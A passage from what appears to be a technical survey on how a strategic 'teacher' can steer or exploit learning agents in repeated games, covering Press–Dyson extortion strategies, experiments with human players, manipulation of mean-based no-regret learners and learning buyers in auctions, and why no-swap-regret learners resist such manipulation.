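Neither rule earns the teacher as much as possible against a Q-learner. Littman and Stone suggest that a teacher in the prisoner's dilemma might beat tit-for-tat by getting a memoryless learner to cooperate, exploiting it for several rounds, and then coaxing it back. The teacher would need to know the learner's update rule and its exact settings. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, assume that the teacher knows the learning algorithm and treat the learner's payoff estimates as the state of a system that the teacher controls. Each of the teacher's moves earns it a payoff and shifts the estimates, and the teacher can plan for both effects. Because the estimates are continuous, Arslantas and colleagues round them to a grid to make planning manageable.

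### How extortion works

Press and Dyson found that a teacher in the prisoner's dilemma can average more than 3 per round without any such calculation during play. Their strategies depend only on what both players did in the previous round. The table below shows one for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Last round | Probability that the teacher cooperates next | Change in the teacher's cooperation | Teacher's payoff minus 1 | Learner's payoff minus 1 |
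|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the teacher cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the teacher's next move with its last one, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the teacher goes from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. The last two columns show how much more each player earned than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. In every row,

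change in cooperation = [(teacher's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1)] / 26

Now add up the expected changes over a long game. The teacher's probability of cooperating is between 0 and 1 at the start and still between 0 and 1 at the end, so the changes can never add up to more than 1 in either direction. Their average per round must therefore shrink towards zero, and so must the average of the expression in square brackets. In the long run,

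teacher's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (learner's average payoff − 1)

This argument comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). In their original proof, Press and Dyson express the players' scores with determinants. The strategy sets one of these determinants to zero, which is why they call strategies of this kind *zero-determinant* strategies.

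The proof makes no assumptions about how the learner plays, so the same equation holds for a learner that has a longer memory or changes its strategy every round. The learner can raise its own payoff only by raising the teacher's by three times as much.

The learner does best by always cooperating. The teacher then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, while the learner averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The learner gets less than it would from mutual cooperation but nearly twice what it would get from mutual defection.

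The same construction works for other extortion factors. If the factor is χ, the most that each player can earn is

teacher: (2 + 13χ) / (2 + 3χ)  learner: (12 + 3χ) / (2 + 3χ)

With χ = 1, both players earn 3, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces this. As χ grows, the teacher's maximum payoff approaches 13/3 (about 4.33) but the learner's falls towards 1, so a greedy teacher gives the learner little reason to cooperate.

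Related strategies called equalizers fix the other player's average payoff at any chosen level between 1 and 3. For example, a teacher that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, holds the other player to an average of 2 whatever that player does. No player can fix its own payoff in this way. Press and Dyson point out that a teacher could use equalizers to train a learner to do almost anything. It could raise the learner's payoff whenever the learner's last thousand moves showed some arbitrary pattern and lower it when they didn't. The teacher would have to make these changes slowly, because it needs many rounds to see how the learner is responding.

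### Which learners give in

Press and Dyson tested extortion on a learner that makes small adjustments to its four probabilities, each of which raises its long-run payoff. With an extortion factor of 5, the learner ended up cooperating fully in every run, which gave the teacher 3.94 and the learner 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. Chen and Zinger later proved it for a class of prisoner's dilemmas. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the proof to players who discount the future. Any sequence of improvements then ends in full cooperation if a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two defectors, and if the discount factor is high enough for extortion to be possible. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor must be above one half.

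The learner in these results compares whole strategies by their long-run payoffs. A fictitious-play learner instead chooses the better action for the current round, so it always defects. The extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so both then earn 1 per round forever. Extortion has the same weakness as Godfather, since both depend on the learner taking into account what the teacher will do in the next round.

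A player who understands what the extortioner is doing may also refuse. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might settle for a smaller share, but it gains nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what the other player does.

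Whether extortion benefits the extortioner also depends on the game's payoffs. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, but when only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector gains 2. That outcome is a combined loss of 1, so both players can end up with less than they would get from mutual defection. The equation applies to losses as well as gains, so an extortioner with a factor of 3 then loses three times as much as the other player.

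### Extortioners among other players

When two extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Both can succeed only if both gains are zero, so each player ends up with 1.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study zero-determinant strategies that do the opposite of extortion. A generous strategy measures payoffs from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and accepts the larger share of any loss. With a factor of 3, it enforces

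3 − own average payoff = 3 × (3 − other player's average payoff)

A generous player never earns more than its opponent. But combining this equation with the extortioner's gives the following average payoffs:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player earns** | 1.5 | 3 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.5 and the generous player earns 1.5. But against either type of opponent, the generous strategy earns more than extortion does, so it replaces extortion in a large population where successful strategies spread. In a very small population, beating one's direct opponent matters more. With these payoffs, extortioners do better in a group of three, the two do equally well in a group of four, and generous players do better in any larger group.

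Stewart and Plotkin find the same pattern with a much wider range of strategies, in simulated populations whose members copy successful players and occasionally try something new. Except in very small populations, players spend over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would by chance. Hilbe and colleagues find that extortion can still help cooperation get started, because extortioners can drift into a population of constant defectors, and more cooperative strategies can then displace the extortioners. Extortion lasts only in very small populations, or when extortioners and their partners belong to separate populations and the extortioners adapt more slowly.

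A player can also teach an extortioner to be fair. Suppose the generous player in the table keeps its strategy fixed and the extortioner looks for the most profitable extortion factor. A factor of 3 earns the extortioner 2.5, a factor of 2 earns it 2.6, and a factor of 1, which is an equal split, earns it 3. Chen and Fu call strategies with this effect "unbending". Another example is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move brought a good payoff and changes it otherwise.

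*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) works out the best strategy that remembers only the last round, for a player who knows its opponents' strategies, and finds that it is often not extortionate. Strategies with a longer memory can do better when there are several opponents. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's result that a longer memory gives no advantage against a single opponent.

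### Extortion against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. The students didn't know they were facing a program. Always cooperating would have earned them the most against every program, and the extortionate programs would then have earned more than the generous ones.

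The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, but people cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people who faced an extortionate program didn't cooperate at all. Cooperating 10 per cent less with the strongly extortionate program cost a person about 1.1 cents per round, but it cost the program 2.9 cents.

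These people may have been punishing unfairness, or they may not have had time to work out that cooperating would earn them more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with 256 students. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from the earlier experiment, varied the game's length between 60 and 500 rounds, and told only some of the students that they were playing against a computer.

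The extortionate program outscored the generous one in only one condition, when students played 500 rounds and knew that their opponent was a computer. It averaged 2.94 per round, against 2.26 for the generous program. Students' cooperation with it rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100, and over the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation. When students didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program scored higher, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60, so lack of time can't fully explain why extortion did worse. People seem to accept an unfair division more readily from a machine, at least once they have learned that resisting doesn't help them.

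McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reach a similar conclusion from the 2014 data. A learner that only tries to raise its own payoff doesn't explain what people did when payoff and fairness conflicted. They also simulate pairing this selfish learner with a fair-minded one, which tries to increase the players' total payoff while keeping their payoffs close together. Two selfish learners reach mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs, but a selfish and a fair-minded learner reach it in most. If both start by defecting, the fair-minded learner tries some cooperation because their payoffs are equal but low. It then learns to cooperate depending on what its partner does. Once this lets the selfish learner raise its own payoff by cooperating, the selfish learner does so, and the fair-minded learner has in effect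 taught it to cooperate without planning to.

People also try extortion themselves. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) finds that they succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt makes cooperation break down. Outside rewards can make extortioners more persistent. In the experiment behind *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a bonus for doing better than their opponent. According to Chen and Fu, opponents sometimes gave up trying to discipline these players and lost to them, although the opponents' occasional defections still reduced what the extortioners earned. Artificial agents can discover extortion as well. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*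 (2024) reports that agents trained against simple learners arrive at strategies much like Press and Dyson's.

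## How much a planner can extract from a no-regret learner

Godfather and extortion strategies don't work on most standard no-regret algorithms, which don't account for how their own moves affect the teacher's later ones. But a teacher that plans ahead can still lead such a learner and, in some games, earn more than the Stackelberg value.

### Regret and running totals

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the learner's payoff when the teacher plays *a* and the learner plays *b*. After *T* rounds, the learner's *external regret* is

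regret = max over *b* of Σ *u*(*a*_t, *b*) − Σ *u*(*a*_t, *b*_t)

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing the same action *b* in every round, and the second is what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, whatever the teacher does, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Good algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to √*T*, which is on the order of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million.

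Regret is calculated with the teacher's moves held fixed. A learner that has cooperated with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds has earned 300, but its regret is 200 because defecting against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, even though tit-for-tat would actually have stopped cooperating if the learner had defected. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however the teacher rewards or punishes it.

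Many of these algorithms are also *mean-based*, a property that Braverman, Mao and colleagues introduced in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total is more than γ*T* behind another's, the learner plays the trailing action with a probability of at most γ. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Common versions of multiplicative weights have this property, and so does EXP3, a related algorithm for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. Under multiplicative weights with step size η, an action whose total is *g* behind another's has a probability of at most e^(−η*g*). With a step size of 0.01, an action that is 500 behind has a probability of less than 0.7 per cent.

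Durmann and Kleber (2026) point out in *Mean-based algorithms* that low regret describes how well a learner has done, while the mean-based property describes what it will do next. An algorithm can have one without the other. Fictitious play, for example, is mean-based but can have high regret. In matching pennies, a teacher that can predict its choices wins every round, although always playing the better of heads or tails would have won the learner at least half of them. They also prove that a learner that sees only its own payoffs can't follow the running totals too closely, because it must keep trying actions that look bad. Its γ can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds so far.

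### What a teacher can secure

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a teacher can always get about its Stackelberg value *V* per round from a no-regret learner. For any small ε, the teacher can earn at least (*V* − ε)*T* over *T* rounds, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than *T*.

The ε is there because of ties. In the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, the teacher, as row player, earns its Stackelberg value of 11/3 by playing Down two thirds of the time, which leaves the learner indifferent between Left and Right. The learner might then choose Left, so the teacher plays Down only 65 per cent of the time, which gives the learner 0.65 from Left and 0.70 from Right. Every round of Left now adds 0.05 to the learner's regret. If its regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can have played Left at most 20,000 times. The teacher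 averages 3.65 when the learner plays Right and 1.65 when it plays Left, so it earns at least 3.61 a round. In a game of 10,000 rounds with a regret of 100, the guarantee falls to 3.25 a round.

For this to work, the teacher must be able to make the intended response strictly better than the alternatives. Deng and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, which is an action that some other action or mixture of actions always matches or beats.

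The teacher can't do noticeably better than this in some games, such as constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner does almost as well as the best fixed response to the teacher's overall mixture of actions, and any gain for the learner is an equal loss for the teacher, so the teacher's total can exceed *V* × *T* by at most the learner's regret. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that the teacher doesn't need to plan ahead in these games. If the teacher best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in every round, its total falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret.

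The other case is any game in which the learner has only two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken. Call the actions Left and Right. The learner's regret for not always playing Right is what it would have gained by switching to Right in the rounds when it played Left. If that regret is low, Left was close to a best response to the teacher's mixture of actions in those rounds. The same reasoning applies to Right in the rounds when the learner played Right. In each group of rounds, the teacher therefore did about as well as it would have by committing to the mixture it played there, so it can't have done much better than its best commitment.

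Deng and colleagues prove that the same limit holds in every game against a no-swap-regret learner, meaning one that could not have raised its average payoff by replacing every use of one action with another.

### How a teacher can get more

With three actions, an ordinary no-regret learner can have low regret overall and still respond badly for half the game. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the teacher picks the row and the teacher's payoff is listed first. The learner's payoff in the top-left cell is 0.05 here, where they use a small value that depends on γ.

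| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.05 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The teacher wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. If the teacher commits to a mixture, the learner plays Right only if the probability of Bottom is at most one half, and even at one half the teacher's expected payoff from Right is 0. The teacher gets 0 if the learner plays Left and −2 if it plays Mid, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

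Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the teacher plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the last 500. The learner always picks the action with the highest running total and breaks ties in the teacher's favor.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next action | Teacher's next payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 25 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
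| 525 | 0 | −475 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 750 | −225 | −250 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 1,000 | −475 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

During the first half, Left builds up a small lead over Right, and Mid falls 500 behind. Once the teacher switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead is gone after 25 rounds. Mid gains 1 a round, so it catches up with Right only as the game ends. In between, the learner plays Right for 475 rounds and the teacher earns 950, an average of 0.95 a round over the whole game.

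The learner acts on an average that no longer describes what the teacher is doing. After 750 rounds, the teacher has played Top two thirds of the time and Bottom one third, and Right is the best response to that mixture. But the teacher has played Bottom in each of the last 250 rounds, and a learner that responded to recent rounds would choose Mid. The learner has some reason to rely on the full record, since Braverman and colleagues note, about a similar case, that it can't know whether a run of bad rounds will continue or is an anomaly.

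The learner's regret is zero. It earned 25 in the first 500 rounds, lost 25 in the next 25, and earned nothing after that, for a total of 0. Playing Mid throughout would have earned it 475 more in the Right rounds and 475 less in the Left rounds, so its total would still have been 0. External regret adds these two differences together, so the large mistake in the second half doesn't show up.

Durmann and Kleber use this game to argue that such learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable. The learner gets the same payoff as it would have at the Stackelberg equilibrium, so the teacher doesn't gain at the learner's expense. However, the learner misses out on the 475 it could have earned by noticing the change.

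A learner that uses multiplicative weights reacts more gradually, which lowers the teacher's payoff in short games. With a step size of 1/√*T*, the same plan earns the teacher about 0.42 a round over 1,000 rounds. Left's lead never exceeds 25, so the learner often chooses Right while the teacher is still playing Top, and each time this lowers the teacher's payoff by 2. Over a million rounds, the lead grows to 25,000 and the teacher earns about 0.92 a round.

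Deng and colleagues prove that the plan beats the Stackelberg value against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a teacher can beat its own Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish over time. Mean-based algorithms are manipulable, but a teacher can't gain such a margin against those that are also no-regret when the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions.

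### Steering as a control problem

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals, so the teacher can treat them as a position it controls. Only the differences between the totals matter, so the position in the example is a pair of numbers, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top changes the position by (+0.05, −1), and each round of Bottom changes it by (−1, +1). The position starts at (0, 0) and reaches (25, −500) after the Top rounds. During the Bottom rounds, it passes through (0, −475) into the region where Right leads and ends at (−475, 0), on the border with the region where Mid leads.

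In each region the learner plays a different action, so the teacher's payoff depends on its own action and on which region the position is in. The teacher has to find the route with the highest average payoff, which is a standard kind of problem in control theory. Deng and colleagues prove that in a long enough game, a teacher with a fixed schedule can get arbitrarily close to the value of the best route against any mean-based learner. They also prove that no fixed schedule can guarantee more against all such learners.

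If every stage of a route lasts twice as long, the average payoff stays the same. A plan therefore sets the fraction of the game to spend on each stage, so the teacher needs to know roughly when the game will end. In the example, the teacher can't easily repeat the lesson, because Left's total has fallen to −475 by the end. Each round of Top raises that total by 0.05, so Left would need 9,500 more rounds to draw level with Right again. During those rounds the learner would play Right, and the teacher would lose 2 a round.

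Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, work out the most that a teacher could earn from any no-regret learner. They use linear programming, which makes the computation easy, to find the best distribution over action pairs for the teacher among those where the learner would not gain on average by switching to one fixed action. In the example, the maximum is about 1.02 per round, so the simple plan already gets most of it.

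The bound applies to the most favourable no-regret algorithm, which Brown and colleagues construct. The learner follows an agreed schedule, but if the teacher departs from the schedule too often, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. Against mean-based learners, the most a teacher can get may be far below the bound. The best distribution may require the learner to play an action that is always worse than another, and a mean-based learner soon stops playing it. Brown and colleagues give a game in which the teacher can't get more than its Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner, even though the bound is higher.

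### Selling to a learning buyer

The first results of this kind came from auctions. Search engines sell advertising space in auctions where bidding one's true value isn't always best, so advertisers often learn how to bid from experience. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders on Bing behaved much like no-regret learners. They ask how much a seller could earn from a single no-regret buyer.

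In their example, the seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn this amount.

Suppose instead that the buyer can bid 0 or 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600. The buyer is a mean-based learner that keeps separate running totals for each of the three values.

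| Value of the item | Total for bidding 1 after 600 free rounds | Change per round at a price of 1 | Buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | after round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | at the very end |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | never |

From rounds 601 to 800, the buyer pays 1 every time, even when the item is worth 1/4. In the last 400 rounds, it pays 1 about half the time. The seller earns 400 altogether, a third more than with the best fixed price.

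The items are worth 600 to the buyer in total, and the seller can get almost all of it by giving the buyer more bids to choose from. The seller times each bid's free and expensive periods so that the buyer always buys but ends up with almost no surplus. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against any mean-based buyer in a long enough game, and that the same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know what the item is worth to the buyer.

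This lure depends on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, overbidding never helps, and a sensible learner can rule it out from the start. The seller can still beat a fixed price by lowering the minimum bid over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 wins in every round at a price of 1/2, but a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first 400 rounds. When the item is worth 1, the buyer could then switch to the lower bid and still win. It keeps paying 1/2 because the higher bid has built up a lead in total payoff that lasts until the end. The seller earns 350, which is more than the 300 from a fixed price but less than the 400 from the first scheme.

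Extracting value from several buyers is harder, because the seller must choose who gets each free item. If it goes to a buyer who values it less than another does, some of the value is lost for good. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) still presents an auction that earns the full expected value from several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm each buyer uses.

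### How hard it is to plan

A teacher that knows both players' payoffs can easily calculate its Stackelberg strategy. For each of the learner's actions, it solves a small linear programme to find the mixed strategy that gives the teacher the highest payoff among those that make that action a best response. It then picks the best of these strategies.

Finding the best sequence of moves is much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always achieve a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence's. This holds for every mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, even if the teacher can randomise and knows the learner's rule exactly. Earlier proofs covered only fictitious play and multiplicative weights.

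The proof turns a problem about networks into a game. For each point in the network, the teacher can raise the running total of one of the learner's actions, then earn a payoff while that total falls back. The learner also has an extra action for every pair of connected points. If the teacher uses both points in a pair, the extra action's total rises above theirs and the learner plays it instead, which earns the teacher nothing. To do well, the teacher must therefore find a large set of points with no connections between them, and even a rough approximation to the largest such set is known to be hard to find.

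*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) shows that planning against a learner can be hard even in games where Nash equilibria are easy to compute. Rank-1 games are one step more complicated than zero-sum games: the two players' payoffs in each cell add up to a number for the row times a number for the column. In these games, it is NP-hard to estimate, within a fixed margin, how much a teacher can earn from a learner that follows replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The problem remains hard if the teacher must use the same mixture throughout, so the difficulty doesn't come only from timing changes in strategy.

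Planning can still be simple in small games of this type. In two-by-two games, the teacher never needs to switch more than once. In one of Overman's examples, the teacher can train or harvest, and the learner has two actions and initially chooses between them at random. Training gives the teacher nothing but rewards the learner for choosing its second action. Harvesting gives the teacher 1 whenever the learner chooses that action. If the game lasts 100 units of time and the learning rate is 0.04, the best plan is to train for about 20 units and harvest for the other 80. This earns about 55, compared with 50 for the best constant mixture. The Stackelberg value would be 100, but this learner adapts too slowly for the teacher to reach it.

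These hardness results offer a learner little protection. They concern finding the best possible plan in large games built to be difficult. A teacher can secure its Stackelberg value without solving a hard problem, and in the game with Top and Bottom a simple two-stage plan earned more than that value. It is also an open question whether planning would remain hard if the payoffs in these games were changed slightly at random.

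### When the teacher doesn't know the learner's payoffs

So far we have assumed that the teacher knows the learner's payoffs. A teacher that doesn't know them can try different strategies and watch how the learner responds, but a mean-based learner responds to the whole record rather than to the latest test. Brown and colleagues construct games in which this slows the search enormously. The learner has a good response to each of the teacher's actions, along with some safe actions that do reasonably well against a mixture of them and give the teacher a payoff of zero. It plays a safe action unless a single teacher action makes up most of the record, so each new test must outweigh all the earlier ones. If each test has to last as long as all the previous tests together, the twentieth is more than 250,000 times as long as the first.

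In these games, the number of rounds a teacher needs to find its Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of teacher actions against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. The search is also reasonably fast against learners whose regret is low over every stretch of the game, such as those that use online gradient descent, because they can't keep playing an action for long just because it did well earlier. A long memory therefore makes a learner harder to exploit until the teacher knows the learner's payoffs, and easier to exploit after that.

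Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) that the search can also fail. They give two games where the teacher's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the teacher uses, some no-regret learner keeps the teacher's payoff below its Stackelberg value in one of the games, by an amount that doesn't shrink over time. A teacher that knew which game it was playing could steer the learner successfully in either. This doesn't contradict the slow search of Brown and colleagues, which assumes that the learner's regret is low throughout the game, not just at the end.

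A teacher that knows something about the learner's update rule can do better. Zhang and colleagues show that it needs only a good enough estimate of the learner's payoffs, obtained within a small fraction of the game. It then commits to a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg strategy, so that the response it wants is still the learner's best one even if the estimate is a little off. The estimate can also differ from the true payoffs by a positive scaling factor, or by a constant added to all the learner's payoffs for a given teacher action, because neither changes the learner's best responses.

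The first of their two examples is a learner with two actions that always shifts towards whichever would have been better in the last round. In the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, a teacher that doesn't know the column player's payoffs could start by playing Down half the time. The learner shifts towards Right, so the teacher tries three quarters and sees a shift towards Left, then tries five eighths, and so on. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold where the learner changes direction, and after ten tests the teacher has located that threshold, which is two thirds, to within 0.001.

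In the second example, the learner uses a version of gradient ascent with a known formula and known step sizes. The teacher can then work out from the size of each adjustment how much the learner would have gained from each action. The learner can add random noise to hide this, but the teacher can repeat the same action many times and average the noise out.

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how a teacher can use outside advice about the learner's algorithm to efficiently approximate its own Stackelberg strategy.

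### More than one learner

A teacher facing one no-regret learner can guarantee itself roughly its Stackelberg value, but this guarantee no longer holds with several learners, because they also respond to each other. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows this with two learners who each earn 1 if they coordinate on either Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. The teacher earns 1 if they settle on Bottom and Right and 0 if they settle on Top and Left. Its Stackelberg value is 1 under the usual assumption that the learners choose the equilibrium best for the teacher. But two no-regret learners can settle on Top and Left and stay there, since neither would gain by switching alone.

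Assuming that the learners choose the worst equilibrium for the teacher doesn't solve the problem. D'Andrea changes the teacher's payoffs to the following:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

Every Nash equilibrium between the two learners now gives the teacher 0. However, the learners can repeat a cycle of Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives the teacher an average of −1/3. Each learner earns 1 in two rounds out of three, and no fixed action would have earned more against the other's moves.

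The cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player can be thought of as receiving a recommended move that it has no reason to disobey. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the learners' moves depend on each other. D'Andrea therefore defines the *correlated Stackelberg value* as the most a teacher can earn by committing to a strategy if the learners then play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the teacher. In the example, this value is exactly −1/3. D'Andrea proves that a teacher can always secure approximately this value if the learners have no internal regret, a condition closely related to no swap regret.

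The teacher has only one action in both of these games, so it can't influence the learners. The examples prove that the two-player guarantee doesn't extend to games with two learners, but they don't measure how much a teacher with more than one action could achieve by steering one learner and letting the other follow.

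## Learning rules that resist manipulation

Deng and colleagues proved that a teacher can earn little more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. Swap regret measures, for each of the learner's actions, how much more the learner would have earned by switching to some other action in the rounds when it played that one.

Let a swap π name a replacement for each of the learner's actions, which can be the action itself. Then

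swap regret = max over π of Σ *u*(*a*_t, π(*b*_t)) − Σ *u*(*a*_t, *b*_t)

Ordinary (external) regret is the special case in which π replaces every action with the same one.

In the Top-then-Bottom example, the learner had no ordinary regret, even though it played Right for the last 475 rounds. But a swap can replace Right with Mid and keep Left. The teacher played Bottom in all of those rounds, and against Bottom, Mid yields 1 and Right yields 0, so the learner's swap regret is 475.

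### Why the teacher can't get more

In the rounds where the learner played some action *b*, the teacher played each of its own actions with some frequency. If *b* is not a best response to that mixture, the learner would have gained by playing a best response in those rounds instead. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all the learner's actions, so a no-swap-regret learner can make such mistakes only if they are very small or very rare.

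If *b* is a best response to the mixture, the teacher did no better over those rounds than it could have by committing to that mixture, just as in games where the learner has only two actions. This is true for each of the learner's actions, and so for the whole game.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret algorithm. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each of its actions, and each copy recommends what to play instead of that action. The learner then picks probabilities that stay the same when it follows all the recommendations. Suppose the copy for Left recommends moving to Right with probability 0.2, and the copy for Right recommends moving to Left with probability 0.6. The learner plays Left with probability 0.75 and Right with 0.25, because the flow from Left to Right (0.75 × 0.2) then equals the flow back (0.25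 × 0.6). Each copy has low regret for its own share of the play, so replacing its action with any other single action would not have done much better.

A learner with low ordinary regret over every stretch of the game can still be manipulated. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, describe a game with three actions per player in which a learner that uses gradient ascent has this property. A teacher that changes its action each time the learner has fully settled on one action still averages 1/2, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3. They also note that a learner must randomise, because a teacher could otherwise predict its every move, as it can with fictitious play in matching pennies.

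### The menu of a learning algorithm

Learning algorithms are difficult to compare because a teacher's best plan against each one can be hard to find. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) avoids this problem by focusing on which outcomes a teacher could bring about instead of how it would do so. The paper describes the outcome of a long game by how often each pair of actions occurred, which is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. The *menu* of a learning algorithm is the set of all long-run outcomes that a teacher can bring about against it, including averages of those outcomes. The teacher picks the outcome that gives it the highest average payoff.

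The table applies this to the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, where the teacher picks the row.

| Learning rule | Outcomes on the menu | Teacher's choice | Teacher earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Up-Left, Down-Left and their mixtures | Down-Left | 2 | 1 |
| Always Right | Up-Right, Down-Right and their mixtures | Down-Right | 4 | 0 |
| Right until the first Down, then Left forever | Up-Right, Up-Left, Down-Left and their mixtures | Up-Right | 3 | 2 |
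| Any no-swap-regret algorithm | Best responses to fixed mixtures, and averages of these | Right, with Down two thirds of the time | 3.67 | 0.67 |

A teacher can always repeat one mixture of actions forever, so every menu must include some reply to each mixture. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any closed, convex set of outcomes that meets this condition is the menu of some learning algorithm.

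They also prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu if the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains this one, because a no-regret learner also ends up best-responding to a mixture that the teacher repeats.

If a learner's menu contains anything more than best-response outcomes, some teacher can take advantage of it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that for any extra outcome, there are teacher payoffs that make it worth more than every best-response outcome. A teacher with those payoffs would get more than its Stackelberg value. A learner therefore needs to have no swap regret to resist manipulation by every possible teacher.

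### Which algorithms are Pareto-optimal

Resisting manipulation limits what the teacher earns, but the learner's objective is its own payoff. One learning algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it earns the learner at least as much for all possible teacher payoffs and more for some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

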